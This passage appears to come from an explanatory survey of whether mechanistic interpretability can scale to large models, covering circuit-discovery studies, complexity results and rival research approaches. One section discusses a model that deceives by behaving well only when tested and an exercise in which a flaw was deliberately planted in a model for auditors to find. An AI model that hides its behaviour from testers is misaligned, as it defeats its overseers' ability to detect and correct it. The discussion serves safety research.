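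In the same year, Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel tested how well people could interpret nine image networks. They showed volunteers pictures that excited a neuron strongly and others that excited it weakly, then asked which of two new pictures would excite it more. From more than 120,000 answers, they found no effect of network size or training set size on interpretability. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the network Olah had studied under the name InceptionV1.

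A third team, Tom Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind, studied how the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla picks the right letter in a multiple-choice question. They found a group of components that seemed to be responsible. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that this took months of intensive work, and that the components did less well when the format of the questions changed slightly.

Two of these studies judged networks one neuron at a time. If larger networks spread their features over neurons differently, single neurons could get harder to explain even if the features stayed as simple. Counting the connections in a whole circuit is a better test, and Gao and colleagues did this for sparse networks of several sizes.

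In one study, making a network wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made it more capable and easier to interpret. Allowing more nonzero weights at the same total size also made it more capable, but harder to interpret. Width probably helps because a wider network can give each task its own neurons. Ten million connections average 1,000 per neuron across 10,000 neurons, but only 250 across 40,000.

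The wider network is slightly more complex by description length, because a description has to specify which of its possible weights are nonzero. If the total number of weights rises tenfold, this takes about 3.3 more bits for each nonzero weight. But the circuits inside get smaller, so a network can become easier for people to understand as it gains parts, as long as the parts don't all connect to each other.

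However, the result covers only small models. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and today's large language models have billions. Nobody has done a comparable test on networks of that size, so we don't know whether an ordinary model with a trillion parameters closes a quotation in a more complicated way than one with a billion.

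### More to search, or more to explain

A larger network can take longer to analyse even if each piece of it is just as readable. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) gives the cost of one automated method of finding circuits. If a researcher includes $L$ places in the network, each with $d$ neurons, and wants a fixed accuracy, then

$$\text{cost} \propto L(L-1)\,d^2$$

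Doubling both numbers multiplies the cost by about 16, but a company that can afford to train a larger model can probably afford this too.

Human time is scarcer. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits. At a day's work per circuit, as in the sparse networks, a million circuits would take one researcher about 4,000 years. Even if every circuit were perfectly clear, the work would be impractical without automation.

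Sarkar gives a reason to expect explanations to get worse as models grow. People can absorb only so much, so an explanation of a larger model has to leave out a larger share of what happens inside it. This argument is convincing for a summary of an entire model, but less so for an explanation of a single task. A larger model may store many more facts about history, for instance, but an account of how it closes quotations doesn't have to include them. Parameter counts also overstate how much there is to leave out, since many parameters can be redundant.

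*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns of a widening gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. The gap can widen even as understanding improves. If researchers can explain 100 of 1,000 abilities this year and 200 of 5,000 next year, they can explain twice as many, but the number of unexplained abilities has risen from 900 to 4,800.

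### Counting possible circuits

Some questions about circuits are hard because there are so many combinations of parts to try. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a toy network with six parts to show what can go wrong. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1, and its parts compute

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0$$

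The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of the two values is 1. The network combines all six parts this way. Equal values cancel out, so the final output is $x_2$.

A researcher can keep or delete each of the six parts, which gives $2^6 = 64$ possible circuits. Sixteen of them produce the right output for every input. The smallest is $v_1$ alone, but $v_2$ and $v_4$ together also work, because $x_1 \oplus x_1 \oplus x_2 = x_2$. Two researchers could therefore explain this network with circuits that both pass the test but have no parts in common.

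One shortcut is to delete parts one at a time and undo any deletion that changes the output. In this network, the method removes only $v_6$, because deleting any one of the other five parts changes the output. This leaves a circuit of five parts, although a circuit of one part would be enough.

A faster method puts the parts in a list and repeatedly halves it to search for a point where the parts up to that point do the job but would fail without the last one. The result depends on the order of the list. In the toy network, this search can return $v_1$ alone, but it returns the whole network if the list starts from $v_6$.

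| Search | Checks for 6 parts | Checks for 1,000 parts | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving a list | About 3 | About 10 | The circuit needs at least one of its parts |
| Repeated single deletions | Up to 21 | Up to about 500,000 | Nobody can remove just one part |
| Trying every subset | 64 | About $10^{301}$ | No smaller circuit exists |

Each check can also be slow. Hadad and colleagues wanted proof that a circuit matches the network over a continuous range of inputs, not only on sampled examples, and they achieved this for image networks commonly used to test such proofs. In their experiments, circuits checked only on samples could stop matching the network after an extremely small change to the input.

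### What Adolfi and colleagues proved

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, show that a better search algorithm can't, in general, be expected to remove the difficulty of finding circuits. They studied multilayer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks that also form a large part of every transformer.

It is NP-complete to decide whether a network contains a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the whole network for one particular input. Anyone can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it, but no known method always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

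The problem remains hard in networks with few layers. Looking only for small circuits doesn't solve it, since 1,000 neurons contain about 8 trillion groups of five. Accepting a circuit that is close to the smallest doesn't help either, under any of the five kinds of approximation that Adolfi and colleagues considered.

Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still, because even checking a candidate circuit can take too long. A network with 100 binary inputs has about $10^{30}$ possible combinations of values. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look right on a set of examples often fail on other inputs.

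Adolfi and colleagues also found questions that computers can answer quickly. To find neurons that respond to every picture in one set and to none in another, a researcher only has to check each neuron in turn. Finding a circuit with at least one essential part is easy too, as the halving search shows. They suspect that a popular automatic method, which deletes components one at a time, gives interesting results because it solves this easier problem well. Its users may believe they have found a minimal circuit when it has many parts it doesn't need.

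*Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, uses this kind of result to challenge the reasoning behind Olah's list. Perfect records of every neuron don't reduce the number of combinations to search, although people in several fields had assumed that being able to fully observe and alter a system would be a shortcut to understanding it.

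### Whether trained networks are the hard cases

A worst-case proof shows only that some networks are hard to search, and training may rarely produce those networks. Finding the shortest route through many cities is also hard in the worst case, yet delivery firms routinely plan good routes. Adolfi and colleagues themselves point out that researchers can translate the one-input problem into a standard logic puzzle that existing programs often solve well in practice.

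They accept that trained networks could have an internal structure that makes circuits easy to find, but say the evidence so far is against it. Existing search methods often disagree, and many of the circuits they find don't behave like the full network. This evidence is weaker than the proofs, because a poor search method would give the same results even on a network that had such a structure.

The sparse transformers show that training can produce helpful structure when engineers aim for it. Nobody has proved that the nine-connection circuit for quotation marks is the smallest possible, but for most purposes this doesn't matter, because an explanation with one extra connection is still a good one. A circuit that is hard to find may still be easy to read. In the toy network, for example, the smallest circuit is a single part, but deleting parts one by one failed to find it.

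### The case against starting from the parts

Hendrycks and Hiscott would put much less effort into tracing neurons and circuits. They argue that weather forecasters don't follow every molecule and that few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. People often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next, and a large model's decisions may likewise depend on too many small factors to list.

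They also argue from size. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, a billion times less. If such a short summary captured the model, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller one. A summary would also tend to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite past results. In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority, after the tool did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to look for patterns across many neurons that are associated with a broad trait such as honesty, and to strengthen or weaken those patterns directly.

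Their argument from size is a good reason to doubt that a paragraph can explain a whole model, but not that researchers can explain one behaviour at a time. The bracket circuit is a counterexample, because the team found a rare case by studying the parts and might not otherwise have thought to test long lists. Working from the top down can also miss rare cases. A pattern that goes with honesty in one collection of examples could fail in another, as the theme of the BERT neuron did.

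### The case for looking inside quickly

Amodei thinks researchers are close to a breakthrough. In 2025 he said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years they would have an "MRI for AI", a scan that reliably finds problems in even very advanced models. Anthropic's goal was to be able to detect most problems by 2027. He worried that this might be too late, since he thought extremely powerful systems could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

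He wants to look inside models mainly because a deceitful one might behave well whenever someone tests it. He compares relying on its behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Barez and colleagues likewise say that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to models that only pretend to share their makers' aims.

As evidence that interpretability can help, Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But these teams knew there was a flaw to find. A company scanning a new model doesn't know whether there is one, so it needs to know how strongly a clean result suggests that there isn't. If researchers have identified 3% of a model's features, finding one for deceit among them would be informative, but not finding one would reveal very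 little about the other 97%. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the field's risks.

### Behaviour first

Holtzman and colleagues want researchers to describe what models do before explaining how they do it. Researchers noticed that transformers could copy unfamiliar names, and this led them to the attention heads that do the copying and then to induction heads. Someone who starts from the neurons may not know which patterns need explaining and which are noise.

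Descriptions of a model's behaviour also last longer than descriptions of its internal workings, because a behavioural test, such as whether a model copies names, works on any design. Before transformers, many language models used a design called the LSTM. Researchers never arrived at a full theory of how LSTMs worked, and several of their tools were useless on the transformers that replaced them.

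Holtzman and colleagues measure how much a described behaviour explains by the mutual information between the model's output, $M$, and what the description predicts about it, $B$:

$$I(M;B) = H(M) - H(M \mid B)$$

Suppose the uncertainty about a model's answers to a set of prompts is 20 bits, and a rule that predicts when the model will start repeating itself removes 2 of those bits. The rule then explains 10% of the output.

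A perfect copy of a deterministic model would explain 100% of its behavior, so the score includes a penalty for long descriptions. The score also depends on the prompts. A rule that works for ordinary English may fail on long strings of gibberish, and a complete account of the mechanism would have to cover both.

In principle, this measure could show what share of a large model's behaviour people can explain, which the research on circuits has not established. But it can only include behaviour that somebody has thought to look for. Nobody had described the failure on long lists until Gao and colleagues worked out the circuit behind it. The deceit that Amodei worries about would be a more serious problem, because a model that behaves differently during tests would lead researchers to describe the wrong behaviour.

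### A theory of averages

Simon and colleagues agree with Olah that researchers can measure everything in a network. They think complexity, rather than opacity, is the obstacle to a theory.

Some researchers propose to study large networks as physicists study a gas, by predicting broad quantities and ignoring most of the detail. Scaling laws are an early example of this approach. These researchers care more about typical behaviour than worst-case guarantees, so the proofs of Adolfi and colleagues are not much of an obstacle to them.

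Engineers can already use some of this theory to apply certain training settings tuned on a small model to a large one, which saves a great deal of computing time. Simon and colleagues also hope to test ideas that circuit researchers often assume, such as that features are directions in the space of activations, or that a circuit occupies only a small part of the network. If theorists can say when these ideas hold, researchers will know which networks their tools should work on.

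Simon and colleagues acknowledge that we can learn little about meaning from averages. They invite anyone who doubts this to write down a formula that distinguishes cats from dogs using the brightness of each pixel. They therefore compare their own work to physics, the study of circuits to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and goals to psychology, and expect to need all three. An engineer with a good theory of averages might predict the next model's loss very accurately without knowing which questions about history it will get wrong.
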